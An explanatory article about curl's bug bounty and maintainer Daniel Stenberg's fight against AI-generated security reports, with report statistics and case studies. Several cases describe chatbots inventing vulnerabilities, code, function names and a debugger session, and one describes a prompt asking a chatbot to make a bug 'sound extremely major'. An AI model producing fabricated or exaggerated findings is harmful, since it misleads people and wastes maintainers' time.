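# Daniel Stenberg's fight against AI-generated bug reports to curl, January 2024 to January 2026

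## curl, its bug bounty and the work of checking a report

curl is a free, open-source program for moving data between a computer and a server. Programmers run it as a command-line tool, in scripts or to test a website, and other software uses the same code through a library, libcurl, whenever it has to fetch or send a file. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. From January 2024 he complained in public, more and more angrily, about people who asked a chatbot to find security flaws in curl and then sent him its answer unchecked. curl was running a bug bounty at the time: a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a security flaw that the project then confirms. Stenberg came to think that the money attracted the bad reports, and at the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying. The reports that arrived afterwards, with no money on offer, give some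 way of telling whether he was right.

Nobody knows how many copies of curl exist. Its license lets anyone put the code into a product without telling the project, and most copies come inside other products, so download counts can't show the total. curl's online handbook estimates more than twenty billion installations, based on chance sightings in "about" boxes, license texts and developers' questions. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, says perhaps thirty billion. Phones, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles contain curl, as do the YouTube app, Spotify and Fortnite. Even if the true figure is several times smaller, a serious flaw in libcurl would affect a large share of the people who own a connected device.

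No company owns curl, and it is not part of a larger foundation. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, typically fifty hours a week, funded by companies that buy support contracts. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) lists the seven long-time maintainers who receive security reports: Max Dymond, Dan Fandrich, Daniel Gustafsson, James Fuller, Viktor Szakats, Stefan Eissing and Stenberg himself. The other six do not work on curl full time, and in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) guessed that they might have only three hours a week for it.

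### Who paid, and how much

The bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, it brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than 100,000 USD. A vulnerability is confirmed when the curl security team accepts the reported flaw as a real security problem.

Earlier attempts at a bounty had achieved little, but one that began on HackerOne lasted. HackerOne is a company whose platform lets outsiders report security flaws privately to software projects. In *curl + hackerone = TRUE*, Stenberg (2019) argued that people who look for flaws choose where to spend their time, and that a project has a better chance of getting some of it if it helps them make a living. The bounty initially paid up to 500 USD for a low-severity flaw, 1,000 for medium, 1,500 for high and 2,000 for critical. curl now defines a low-severity flaw as one that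 is very hard or unlikely to be exploited, and a critical flaw as one that lets an attacker take over a computer remotely, in a common setup, without its user doing anything.

Donations funded the rewards, so the team started well below the maximum amounts. It paid a total of 1,400 USD for six flaws in the first year. In *Possibly higher bug bounties*, Stenberg (2019) had advertised up to 32,000 USD for certain high or critical flaws, thanks to the file-storage company Dropbox. As of mid-2020, however, the largest reward had been 700 USD.

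In September 2021 the Internet Bug Bounty took over the payments. HackerOne runs this fund, with contributions from companies, to reward people who find flaws in widely used open-source software. Stenberg writes in *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (2021) that he was skeptical at first and agreed on the condition that curl's team alone would decide what counted as a vulnerability. The fund set the amounts and sent the money. Until HackerOne paused the fund for new submissions in March 2026, its policy gave the finder 80% of each reward and the software project 20% (HackerOne, 2026), so curl earned a little from every flaw for which someone claimed a reward.

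Rewards grew considerably under the new payer. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, put them at roughly 500 USD for a low-severity flaw, 2,500 for a medium one and almost 5,000 for a high one. The maximum was 10,000 USD for a critical flaw, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), which covers a talk Stenberg gave at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels. Nobody collected that sum, because curl confirmed no critical flaws while the bounty ran. Stenberg called it a "pipe dream" but still blamed it for the habit of labeling every report critical. By October 2024 the bounty had paid 27 people, and five of them had received about 69% of the money. Harry Sintonen alone had earned 29,620 USD for 25 flaws.

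The Stack, a technology news site, found smaller totals on curl's HackerOne profile, which showed 82 resolved reports and 16,300 USD. The dollar figure is probably lower because the Internet Bug Bounty took over paying the rewards. By then curl had spent almost 17,000 USD of its own money, close to the profile's figure, and researchers claimed later rewards through the fund's separate HackerOne page. The difference of five in the number of flaws is harder to explain, and neither Stenberg nor The Stack does so.

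A hacker writing as AMR on the site of Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, put the bounty's totals at 78 vulnerabilities and 86,000 USD. These figures look out of date. Stenberg, posting as bagder on Mastodon, counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities in April 2025, and 86,000 USD falls between the 84,260 USD he reported in October 2024 and the 90,000 USD the total had passed by July 2025.

### One report, from submission to closing

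Stenberg described the procedure in September 2025, when curl was receiving three or four reports a week. A reporter files a suspected flaw on HackerOne, where only the reporter and the security team can see it. Someone on the team answers within an hour on average. The team then triages the report, which means reading it, testing its claim and deciding what it is. Several members usually take part, and triage can take from hours to several days. If the claim might have merit, they run any demonstration code the reporter supplied and send back questions. By Stenberg's count, the median time from filing a report to confirming a real security problem was 36 hours in October 2024.

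A confirmed vulnerability requires much more work. The team and the reporter agree on its severity, sometimes after a long argument, since reporters tend to rate their findings several degrees more severe than the team does. They also write a first patch. For a low or medium flaw, the team proposes the patch in curl's public code without mentioning security, which allows time to test it. A patch for a high or critical flaw stays out of the public code until about 48 hours before the next release, so that attackers have little time to study it.

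Next the team writes an advisory that traces which versions contain the flaw and which change to the code introduced it, and assigns a CVE, the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability. curl has the authority to issue its own. Distributors of open-source operating systems get about a week's warning. On release day, never more than eight weeks away, curl publishes the CVE, closes the report and opens the whole exchange to the public. (The project has since changed part of this: curl now asks reporters to file low and medium flaws in the open from the start.)

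Reporters could claim a reward only after the flaw had been patched and an advisory published, so under the rules they could not earn anything by inventing one. If money drew the bad reports, the people sending them either hoped to be paid anyway or did not know how the bounty worked.

Most reports never led to an advisory. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the statuses a project can give a report when closing it. "Resolved" is for a vulnerability the project has fixed. "Informative" is for valid information that needs no security action, and curl has mostly used it for ordinary bugs, which the team moves to the public bug tracker. "Not applicable" is for a report that shows neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

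Stenberg uses "AI slop" for a report that a chatbot wrote and a person sent unchecked, describing a flaw that does not exist. The label is his own, not a HackerOne status. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (bagder), his public list of such reports, had 36 entries by November 2025. He uses "human slop" for a report that is just as worthless but that he cannot show came from an AI. In a Mastodon thread in December 2025, Stenberg (2025) wrote that "it's very hard to assess what is slop", and suspected that many people fooled by a chatbot were passing on its claims in their own words. His counts of AI slop are therefore probably too low.

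Stenberg published running totals at several points:

| Count as of | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 112 | 6 | not given | not given |
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 77 | 274 |
| October 2024 | 477 | 73 | 92 | 311 (and one still open) |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 104 | 338, of which 11 marked AI slop |

The confirmed rate can be calculated from these totals by dividing confirmed vulnerabilities by all reports submitted in the same period. Stenberg puts it above 15% in earlier years and below 5% from the start of 2025. The totals are consistent with his figure for the earlier years as a whole, but not for the first year. Between April 2019 and April 2020, the team confirmed 6 of 112 reports, or 5.4%, which is not much higher than in 2025. From then until January 2024, it confirmed 58 of 303, or 19%.

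curl had seen a very low rate of confirmed reports before, and it had done little harm. About 80% of the first year's reports concerned things that the bounty expressly excluded. Many people warned that anyone could edit curl's wiki, which was meant to be publicly editable. Others later reported "information exposure" on a website whose entire contents were already in a public code repository. The team could close such reports in minutes. The confirmed rate doesn't measure how long each bad report takes to reject, and that time later wore the team down.

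### Why refuting a false report takes so long

At curl, security reports take priority over almost everything else, including ordinary bugs that annoy users every day. This is partly because so many devices are at risk, and partly because the project feels an obligation to researchers who do it a favor by reporting a flaw privately when they could have announced it to the world. Other projects share this sense of obligation. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, recalls telling new members that they could ignore any other feedback but not security reports.

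A real report can occupy a maintainer for days. Stenberg (2023), in *[Daniel's week] October 6, 2023*, told his mailing list about one that arrived on a Saturday morning. It was plainly not the usual "gold digger" report, and it made his whole week more intense than he had planned. A team cannot reserve this effort for real reports, because it finds out which ones are real by investigating them.

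A reporter can claim in one sentence that a function in curl has a buffer overflow, which means that it can write more data into a block of memory than the block holds. To check the claim, a maintainer has to find the function, follow the data that reaches it, check what limits the data's size along the way and perhaps build a test. If the maintainer finds nothing, they may have missed something, so they read the code again or ask the reporter to explain. The behavior may also be real but documented, in which case it is usually not a vulnerability.

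A reporter can do much of this work by supplying a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the flaw. Stenberg writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that the team needs one anyway, so a reporter who leaves it out is leaving the team to create it. He also asks reporters to remember that almost any number of people can look for flaws in a project, but only a handful of overloaded maintainers receive their reports.

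Before chatbots, Stenberg was already getting plenty of junk from people he called luck seekers, who searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in whatever matched. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg (2024) writes that this had never been a big problem because bad reports were easy to recognize. A long, well-organized report used to be at least weak evidence that its author had spent time on the code. Brockmeier reports Stenberg's view that people once had to invest a lot of effort to find something to report, whereas asking a chatbot for a flaw takes almost none, and the chatbot will make the flaw sound as horrible as the user likes. Checking a report still takes the maintainers as much effort as before. In October 2024 Stenberg warned that enough good-looking junk could cause "a denial of service in the project", since the team has to halt other activities while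 it deals with the reports.

HackerOne penalizes bad reports only lightly. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points and loses five each time a project closes one of the account's reports as not applicable. An account with no valid reports would reach zero after twenty such closings, and the score cannot go lower. A falling score limits how many reports the account may submit over a set period, but the owner can open another account. Reporters lose no points when a report is closed as informative, so some argue for that status, which takes up more of the team's time.

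## January 2024: two invented vulnerabilities and the first complaint

On 2 January 2024 Stenberg published *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. LLM is short for large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and the joke is that the abbreviation contains no I. He had avoided writing about AI until two security reports changed his mind, one from October 2023 and one from the last week of December.

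### The fix that had not leaked

In the autumn of 2023, Stenberg announced that curl would soon publish CVE-2023-38545, a vulnerability the team had rated high severity. The day before publication, shelldoit (2023), in *[Critical] Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet*, warned the team that the details were already public. If so, attackers could have exploited the flaw before a fixed version was available.

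shelldoit had "searched in the Bard", meaning Google's chatbot of the time. Bard had supplied a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it, the identifier of the change and a short biography of Stenberg, who had supposedly made it. shelldoit pasted in all of this, along with a notice from Bard advising users to treat the code with caution, and demanded that curl remove the information from the internet.

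There was nothing to remove, because Bard had invented the fix. It described an integer overflow, a number too large for the space reserved for it, in the function that programs use to set curl's options. The invented fix checked a timeout value, but half of the check could never trigger, because it tested whether a number was larger than its type can hold. The real flaw was in curl's code for SOCKS5 proxies, servers that relay a connection. Stenberg explained in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) that curl should not pass a very long host name to such a proxy. If the proxy responded slowly, however, curl lost its record that the name was too long and copied the name into a block of memory that could be too small for it. In a buffer overflow like this one, the extra data overwrites whatever lies next to the block, and an attacker who controls that data may be able to take over the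 program.

Stenberg concluded that Bard had mixed details from older, published vulnerabilities into a new one. The mention of Bard made this easy to see, and the team closed the report without much research. When Stenberg posted it on Mastodon that October, one person replied by asking readers to imagine the same report without the mention of Bard. Kurt Seifried, who had worked at the software company Red Hat, replied that projects couldn't make reporters pass a skill test, because an unlikely person occasionally finds something real, and that he expected people to burn out.

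### The WebSocket report of 28 December

The second report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024), looked far better than the first and linked to a specific line of curl's code. WebSocket is a protocol that keeps a connection open so that both sides can send messages at any time. To start a connection, curl sends the server a random value called a nonce. The line copied the nonce with strcpy, a C function that copies text until it reaches an end marker, without checking whether the destination buffer has room. According to the report, a nonce that was too long would overflow the buffer and might let an attacker run their own code.

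The reported overflow could not happen, although the line was real and strcpy is rightly distrusted. The nonce is generated by curl itself, which encodes 16 random bytes as 24 characters. These need 25 bytes with the end marker, and the buffer held 40. The code also checked the length before copying. The second of the report's three steps for reproducing the flaw, supplying a nonce longer than the buffer, was therefore impossible. The report included no demonstration code, and its proposed fix was to use strncpy, a variant that stops at a given length.

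Stenberg saw none of this at first. The report was in good English and included details and a fix. He had never come across the user, who had a decent reputation on HackerOne and had filed reports elsewhere. He sent his standard reply, saying that the team would investigate. He was fairly relaxed because curl's WebSocket code was still experimental and the bounty did not cover it.

Nineteen minutes later he had read the code three times without finding an overflow. He asked the reporter exactly where and how it would happen.

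The answers were hallucinations, statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact. One began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", as a reader pointed out under Stenberg's post. The reporter then presented vulnerable code that does not exist in curl. According to The Stack's *Hallucinated vulnerability disclosure for Curl generates disgust*, Stenberg answered that the code looked like the reporter's own edit, and that it seemed odd "to complain about code you wrote yourself". The replies also kept addressing the wrong person. When Stenberg asked why, the reporter blamed a mix-up with the "other triager of other program", as quoted by a commenter under Slashdot's *Open Source Maintainers Are Drowning in Junk Bug Reports Written By AI* (2024). If that was true, the reporter was having a similar conversation with at least one other project.

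That afternoon Stenberg closed the report as not applicable, complaining of "mumbo jumbo". He could not prove that a language model had written the answers, but they showed several signs of it. Sandeep Singh of HackerOne told The Stack that online tutorials often use strcpy to teach buffer overflows, so the reporter may have found the function in curl's code and asked a chatbot to write the rest, without understanding the code around it.

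The Stack described the report as an attempt to gain a reward, but it could not have earned one because the bounty excluded experimental code. The reporter may not have read the rules, so money could still have been the motive, but the published report doesn't mention payment.

### Why better rubbish costs more

Stenberg's main argument, under the heading "Better crap is worse", was that the team takes longer to reject a bad report when it looks more convincing. The Bard report was quick to reject because its author revealed that it came from Bard, while the WebSocket report took several rounds of questions over most of a day.

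Stenberg thought it would be unfair to reject every report that sounds like a chatbot wrote it. Many reporters are not fluent in English, and he found nothing wrong with using AI to translate or phrase a report. People who write poor English also find real vulnerabilities. Signs of AI in the text therefore told him little about whether the claim was true, and he still had to check the code.

Two reports in three months are little evidence of a growing problem, and Stenberg did not present them as a flood. According to his post, the team had confirmed 15.4% of the 415 reports received since 2019, closed 18.6% as informative and rejected the other 66%. These figures are a useful baseline because most of the rejected reports date from before chatbots were in common use. Even without chatbots, a project with a bounty could expect about two in three reports to be worthless.

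curl's confirmed rate at the start of 2024 looks fairly healthy compared with the Apache Software Foundation's. According to The Stack, the foundation, which oversees more than 350 open-source projects, received 22,600 emails at its security address in 2022. Many were unedited output from scanning tools, and only 2.3% of what it triaged turned out to be legitimate. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because anyone can send an email, while a HackerOne report requires an account and a form.

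### What he conceded and what he expected

The post is milder than its title. Stenberg wrote that he had not yet seen a good example of AI finding security problems, but he was convinced that tools that worked at least part of the time would come along, as they did in late 2025. He also thought that adding even an "ever so tiny" human check would greatly improve the results, and that this would stay true for a long time. He complained about people who skipped the check and left it to him.

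Stenberg expected more such reports. Language models were easy to use and widely available, and he was sure that people would keep trying to earn "quick reward money". As with email spam, the burden would fall on the recipient. He also suspected that maintainers would get better at spotting AI-written text and start dismissing reports because of it, which would hurt people who used AI only to translate.

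Stenberg was already blaming the money, but the only evidence he offered was the existence of the bounty and his experience with luck seekers.

He also wanted to ban reporters. He wrote that HackerOne had no function for this, that a lower reputation score was only a small nudge, and that he had asked the company for something better. He later added a correction saying that the function existed and he had looked in the wrong place.

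HackerOne was less worried. Singh told The Stack that the company had seen no substantial increase in reports written with AI, although he thought more were likely. He also said that HackerOne's staff try to reproduce each vulnerability before passing the report to the customer. Even if they did so in this case, Stenberg still read the code three times himself.

Within four days LWN, Hacker News, The Register, Slashdot and The Stack had picked up the post, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] January 6, 2024*. Several readers suggested charging reporters a small fee or asking for a one-dollar donation. Another objected that not everyone can pay, so curl would either lose some useful reports or have to open a second, free channel. The project also had a tradition of making contributing as easy as possible.

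### A quiet year until November

For most of 2024, the number of reports did not match the forecast. By Stenberg's running totals, curl received 62 reports between the January post and October 2024, or six to seven a month, slightly fewer than the average since 2019. The team confirmed nine (14.5%) as vulnerabilities, classed 15 as ordinary bugs, and rejected 37 (60%) as neither, a slightly smaller share than in the baseline. One report was still open. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) put the rate of incoming reports in 2026 at four to five times that of 2024.

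Stenberg later said things had slowly got worse in the second half of 2024, and his public list of slop reports suggests the change came late in the year. The Bard and WebSocket reports are the first two entries, and the third dates from about early November 2024, judging by its HackerOne number. The list contains only reports he chose to include, so there may have been others in between.

Two of the next entries are also about strcpy. rootgh0st (2024), in *Buffer overflow in strcpy*, and tix01 (2024), in *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution*, both rated their findings critical. curl made the two reports public less than four weeks apart, and they open in almost the same words, with a "classic" buffer overflow "triggered by the unsafe use" of the function. Two people may have asked a chatbot the same question, or one person may have submitted both reports.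 A year later curl banned strcpy from its code, having already banned strncpy, the replacement that the WebSocket reporter had recommended. The main reason was to make copying safer, but Stenberg (2025), in *no strcpy either*, calls the function a "honey pot" for invented vulnerabilities and mentions as a side benefit that chatbots would have no strcpy left to report.

By then complaints were coming from outside curl too. Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, helps triage reports for several projects, including the main implementation of the Python programming language and the package installer pip, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024). In early December he published a warning about reports that were "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated", and pointed to curl's experience in January. His main objection,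 like Stenberg's, was that they looked legitimate at first glance and took time to refute. He feared that maintainers would burn out.

*Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024) listed language models, false alarms from scanning tools, and reporters who don't think critically as possible causes of such reports, but did not list reward money.

Larson wanted projects to treat such reports as if they were malicious, even when the sender meant well. heise online's *To the point of burnout* lists his suggestions, which include limiting how many reports a person can send, publicly naming people who send AI reports, and using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. CAPTCHAs would probably have done little for curl, since a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can also solve a puzzle. A Slashdot commenter who looked at the Bard report, the WebSocket report and one from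 December concluded that people had sent all three, because bits of uncertain English appeared between the chatbot's paragraphs. Larson didn't expect much from technology either, and told IT Brew, in *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025), that he saw few feasible solutions that would scale.

He asked people not to use AI to look for vulnerabilities at all, which went further than Stenberg had in January. Stenberg soon moved closer to that position. On Sunday 8 December, napol-webug (2024) reported a flaw in the code that turns IP addresses into readable text, in *Buffer Overflow Risk in Curl_inet_ntop and inet_ntop4*, and apologized in advance in case the report was wrong. The report was wrong, and the reporter's answers to Stenberg's questions soon contradicted each other. Stenberg replied that curl received AI slop like this "regularly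 and at volume", as quoted in *Python security developer-in-residence decries use of bots that ‘cannot understand code’*. The team closed the report and marked it as spam, and the reporter complained.

Stenberg then changed curl's bounty page to require reporters to say whether they had used AI, and to strongly recommend against using it. Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2024*, was "pretty sure" that this would have no effect, but it gave him something to link to when he answered the next AI-generated report.

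That Friday, somebody filed at least twelve AI-written bug reports against widely used projects, including curl, on GitHub, where curl keeps its public code and bug tracker. In some of them, the user had accidentally pasted the whole conversation with ChatGPT. The user had first asked for the "major bug" in a piece of code. ChatGPT invented one, and the user told it to write a bug report and "make it sound extremely major". GitHub removed the account and all its reports within four hours. The user was probably not after a reward from curl, which took its bounty reports through HackerOne and paid nothing for ordinary bugs.

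## May 2025: the HTTP/3 report and "effectively being DDoSed"

curl's developers spent the first weekend of May 2025 in Prague, at their annual meeting, and Stenberg gave six of the talks. That weekend the year's sixth piece of AI slop reached curl's HackerOne inbox, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, told his mailing list that he "felt that enough is enough". A user named evilginx had sent it, and HackerOne had given it the number 3125832.

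### A loop between two streams

HTTP/2 and its successor HTTP/3 let a program fetch many files from a web server over one connection, each in its own stream. In HTTP/2, the program can also mark one stream as dependent on another to show the server which file to send first. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could attack curl by making stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 depend on stream 3. A program that follows such a chain without checking for loops never reaches the end. In evilginx's account, curl's code kept calling itself until it had overwritten part of its own memory. That would crash curl and might let the server run its own code on the user's machine.

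Programs do sometimes fail on loops like this, but HTTP/3's designers left out stream dependencies, which hardly anyone now uses even in HTTP/2. The curl project later found a real flaw in its code for HTTP/2 stream dependencies, described in *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026). It occurs when the application using curl sets a rarely used option, resets the transfer and then closes it, and involves neither a loop nor a malicious server.

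evilginx rated the finding high and laid it out like a consultant's "Penetration Testing Report", in seven numbered parts. These included code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, a guide to analyzing the crash and advice on defending against it. The WebSocket report of December 2023 had contained no demonstration code at all. Two gaps suggest that nobody had read the text through before sending it: no name follows "Prepared by", and the summary of the impact consists of the digit 1.

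### What the team found when it checked

To run the attack, the team first had to modify aioquic, a real Python library for QUIC, the protocol that carries HTTP/3. evilginx supplied a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. According to Purdy's article on the technology site Ars Technica, *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, the patch did not apply to the latest versions of aioquic. It could hardly have applied to any version, because its header lists nine new lines but only five follow, and git, the tool that applies such patches, rejects a file whose line counts don't add up. The attack code is also careless, with a comment that gives the number of streams as 100 above a loop that opens 50.

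According to the crash guide, the team was to run curl in GDB, a debugger that can pause a program and show what is in its memory. They were to pause curl at a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, where it would crash. Stenberg replied, "There is no function named like this", as quoted in The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025). The name is plausible, though, because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for QUIC.

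GDB cannot show a crash inside a function that doesn't exist, so the debugger session was made up as well. It was a good imitation, with one of the processor's registers supposedly holding 4141414141414141. In hexadecimal, 41 is the code for the letter A, and people who test exploits often flood a program with As so they can recognize their own data if it turns up in the wrong place. evilginx's server sends 65,535 As on each stream. An experienced reader would take that register value to mean that the attacker's data had reached the processor. Stenberg listed the function, the debugger session, the crash and the register contents under the heading "LIES" in his slides for the talk that Brockmeier covered.

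The answers to the team's questions were no better. When the team asked about the patch, evilginx explained how to apply a patch with git but did not send a working one. The reply also included answers to questions nobody had asked, such as "What is a Cyclic Dependency?", and advice on protecting programs other than curl.

Searching curl's code for the function's name takes seconds, but a failed search doesn't prove that the function doesn't exist, because it could be in one of the libraries curl uses or in a different version. Harry Sintonen, the most successful of curl's bounty hunters, wrote on Mastodon that when challenged, evilginx pointed to older or newer versions and identified them by codes that did not exist. The team then had to check those too. A maintainer writing as icing told evilginx that "this report and your other one seem like an attack on our resources", according to a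 reader who quoted the comment in a Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces. The other report was probably one about HTTP/2, which comes just before this one in Stenberg's public list and has a HackerOne number only twelve lower.

Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he was "a little bit inexperienced back then" and had wasted far too much time on the report. But it took hours rather than days, as evilginx dated the report 4 May and curl made it public that afternoon.

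### Had this worked elsewhere?

Sintonen believed evilginx was deliberately committing fraud. He thought many organizations cannot afford an expert to examine a difficult report, so they find it cheaper to pay the reward. He also thought evilginx had misjudged curl, whose team knows its code far better than most companies know theirs. As evidence, he linked to the user's HackerOne profile. Randy Clinton, a software engineer, commented on LinkedIn that evilginx seemed to have earned over 1,900 USD from companies including Adobe and Starbucks.

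This is better evidence of a money motive than anything Stenberg offered in January 2024, since this reporter had apparently collected rewards before. But it doesn't show that the companies paid for invented flaws. evilginx may have found real flaws in simpler systems, such as websites, and then asked a chatbot about a C program that was too hard. Stenberg told Purdy that the senders of that week's slop seemed to want either bounty money or reputation. Any who wanted reputation would still have a reason to report to curl after it stopped paying.

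The penalty for submitting the report was small or nonexistent. Gooding (2025) writes in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* that evilginx closed the report as not applicable and so lost no reputation points. Purdy writes that curl closed it, in which case evilginx would have lost five points under HackerOne's rules.

### The LinkedIn post of 4 May

Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn, "That's it. I've had it". Anyone reporting a flaw in curl through HackerOne would now have to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Those who said yes could expect a stream of questions meant to prove "actual intelligence", and the project would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed", he wrote, adding that the project would charge people for the wasted time if it could. He said curl had still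 not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

The post is often dated 6 May, the day Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted it in full and Rudra (2025), in *Curl is Done With AI Slop*, covered it for a Linux news site. Stenberg wrote it two days earlier. The long number in the LinkedIn post's address contains its creation time. Dividing the number by 2 to the power of 22 gives milliseconds since the start of 1970, which works out to Sunday 4 May at 15:43 UTC. HackerOne lists 15:52 as the disclosure time of the report that had angered Stenberg. If that time is also in UTC, he posted nine minutes before the report became public.

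According to LinkedIn, the post appeared on screens 512,000 times. By 20 May it had over 250 comments and 600 reposts. Stenberg considered it one of his most widely shared posts, and told Purdy he was "super happy" about the attention because it might get something done.

His statement about valid reports could only cover the AI use he knew about. The HackerOne form had not asked about AI until that weekend, so he knew a reporter had used it only if they mentioned it or it was obvious from the text. Someone who used a chatbot, checked the result and explained the flaw in their own words would have looked like any other good reporter. The statement was also out of date by May 2026. By then, AI tools had found probably a dozen or more of curl's published vulnerabilities, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026).

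### Was it a denial of service?

DDoS stands for distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers send a server so many requests that it can no longer serve its real users. Five days after the post, Stenberg published figures that allow a comparison with those from January 2024:

| | April 2019 to January 2024 | 1 January to 9 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 415 | 32 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 64 (15.4%) | 2 (6.3%) |
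| Ordinary bugs | 77 (18.6%) | 10 (31.3%) |
| Neither | 274 (66.0%) | 20 (62.5%), of which 6 marked AI slop |

Curl received 32 reports in just over 18 weeks. That is fewer than two a week, only slightly more than in 2024. Twenty of them showed neither a vulnerability nor a bug, a share no higher than before chatbots. Stenberg marked only six of those 20 as AI slop, although he suspected some of the others.

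The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen by more than half, but the six slop reports don't account for the drop, since without them the rate would still be only 2 of 26, or 7.7%. At the old rate, about five of the 32 reports would have been real vulnerabilities, and chance would produce two or fewer roughly one time in nine. Still, Stenberg had some reason to worry, because nobody had reported a real vulnerability since 23 January.

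He was calmer in the comments under his post. AI reports were "still not drowning us", he wrote, but "the trend is not looking good". He told Purdy that four had arrived that week. If his two counts are consistent, most of the year's slop had arrived within a few days, during and around a weekend when he was also running a conference. That timing probably explains the post's tone better than the yearly total does.

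The comparison with an attack fits the work each report creates much better than it fits the number of reports. Stenberg told his mailing list that the issue was "not actually about AI" but about the imbalance of effort between reporters and maintainers. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he called the work that reporters once had to do "a built-in sort of balance" and described prompts that demand at least 400 lines from ChatGPT. One reporter accidentally left the prompt in the report, and it ended with "and make it sound alarming".

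Attackers can also bring down a server with few requests if each one makes it do enough work, so Stenberg could be right despite the low count. That depends on how much of the team's time the reports took, and he had no measurements. He wrote only that the team generally spends "several man hours" on each report. If each of the six had taken ten hours, the total would come to a little more than three hours a week over 18 weeks, shared among seven people. This is modest for a team, but it is as much time as Stenberg thought a part-time maintainer might have for curl in a week.

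The project's other work continued despite the reports. In the two weeks after the post, Stenberg published a test version of the next curl release and an update to a related tool, and reorganized a large part of the code. He worried more about slower effects, which he listed in his FOSDEM slides as less activity elsewhere, a greater risk of rejecting a real report, and harm to the maintainers' sleep and mental health.

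The senders don't resemble attackers much either. Nothing suggests that they worked together, and many meant no harm. On the same slides, Stenberg lists money as one reason for the reports, but also writes that many reporters think they have a case and that people believe AI can really do this. In the program entry for the talk that Brockmeier covered, he blames "sloppy humans" for the denial of service. The reports were distributed in the sense that they came from many unconnected people, so curl could not solve the problem by blocking a few of them.

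### The question and the bans

heise online's *cURL maintainer* mentions that Stenberg posted a screenshot of the new question on Mastodon. It was a stricter version of what he had tried in December 2024, when he put a disclosure rule on the bounty page, where reporters could overlook it. Now they had to answer before they could submit anything.

Commenters on LinkedIn immediately doubted that the checkbox would work. Damian Mulligan, a developer, wrote that people who wanted to abuse the system would do so "regardless of a checkbox being present". Another engineer, Hasnain Lakhani, asked what would happen when people lied. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the question about AI use had worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Reporters who admitted it got a stream of extra questions. They could avoid these by lying, at little additional risk, because the team couldn't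 prove that a text came from a chatbot.

Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 16, 2025*, wrote that curl had received four reports in the week after his count. He judged one to be AI slop and banned the sender. The other three took "lots of scrutiny" and turned out not to be vulnerabilities either, though two of the week's reports led to bug fixes.

Stenberg acknowledged at FOSDEM that a banned reporter can open a new account the next day. A ban also comes too late to save any work on the report that prompted it. evilginx had already filed two reports by the time Stenberg announced the policy. Bans could therefore reduce the team's work only if the same accounts would otherwise have filed more reports, and Stenberg's counts don't separate returning reporters from new ones.

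Slop kept arriving under the new rules. Of the 36 reports on Stenberg's list, 21 came after the HTTP/3 report, so curl collected more examples in the six and a half months after the announcement than in the 19 months before it. The bans may have prevented some reports, but neither they nor Stenberg's public shaming ended the problem. He later added a sentence to the submission page asking reporters to be brief and not to use an AI to "blab hundreds of lines".

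### Rules for using AI

On Monday 12 May, Stenberg asked curl's developers to help write an AI policy because of the "ever increasing AI slop rate" (Stenberg, 2025, *AI guidelines*). Several of them revised his draft, and he added it to curl's contribution guide that Thursday.

His policy was mild, considering how angry he had been a week earlier. It did not prohibit AI, because he thought curl could not enforce a ban and would not benefit from one. It was even softer than his advice of December 2024.

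curl asks people who find a problem with an AI tool to say so, to check that the problem exists and behaves exactly as the tool describes, and then to write the report themselves. This last request is practical. A reporter who has to explain a flaw in their own words may notice that they don't understand it, or that it isn't there. The project "immediately" bans people who send "made up fake reports". On LinkedIn, Stenberg had threatened to ban people for AI slop, but under the written rule an invented flaw is enough, whoever or whatever wrote it.

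The project also accepts code written with AI if it meets the usual standards for style, tests and documentation. Contributors who leave visible signs of AI in their code "have more work to do". Reporters are welcome to use translation tools, but the project's guidelines suggest that they mention the tool, since a maintainer might otherwise mistake the slightly robotic text for slop. Stenberg had predicted this kind of mistake in January 2024.

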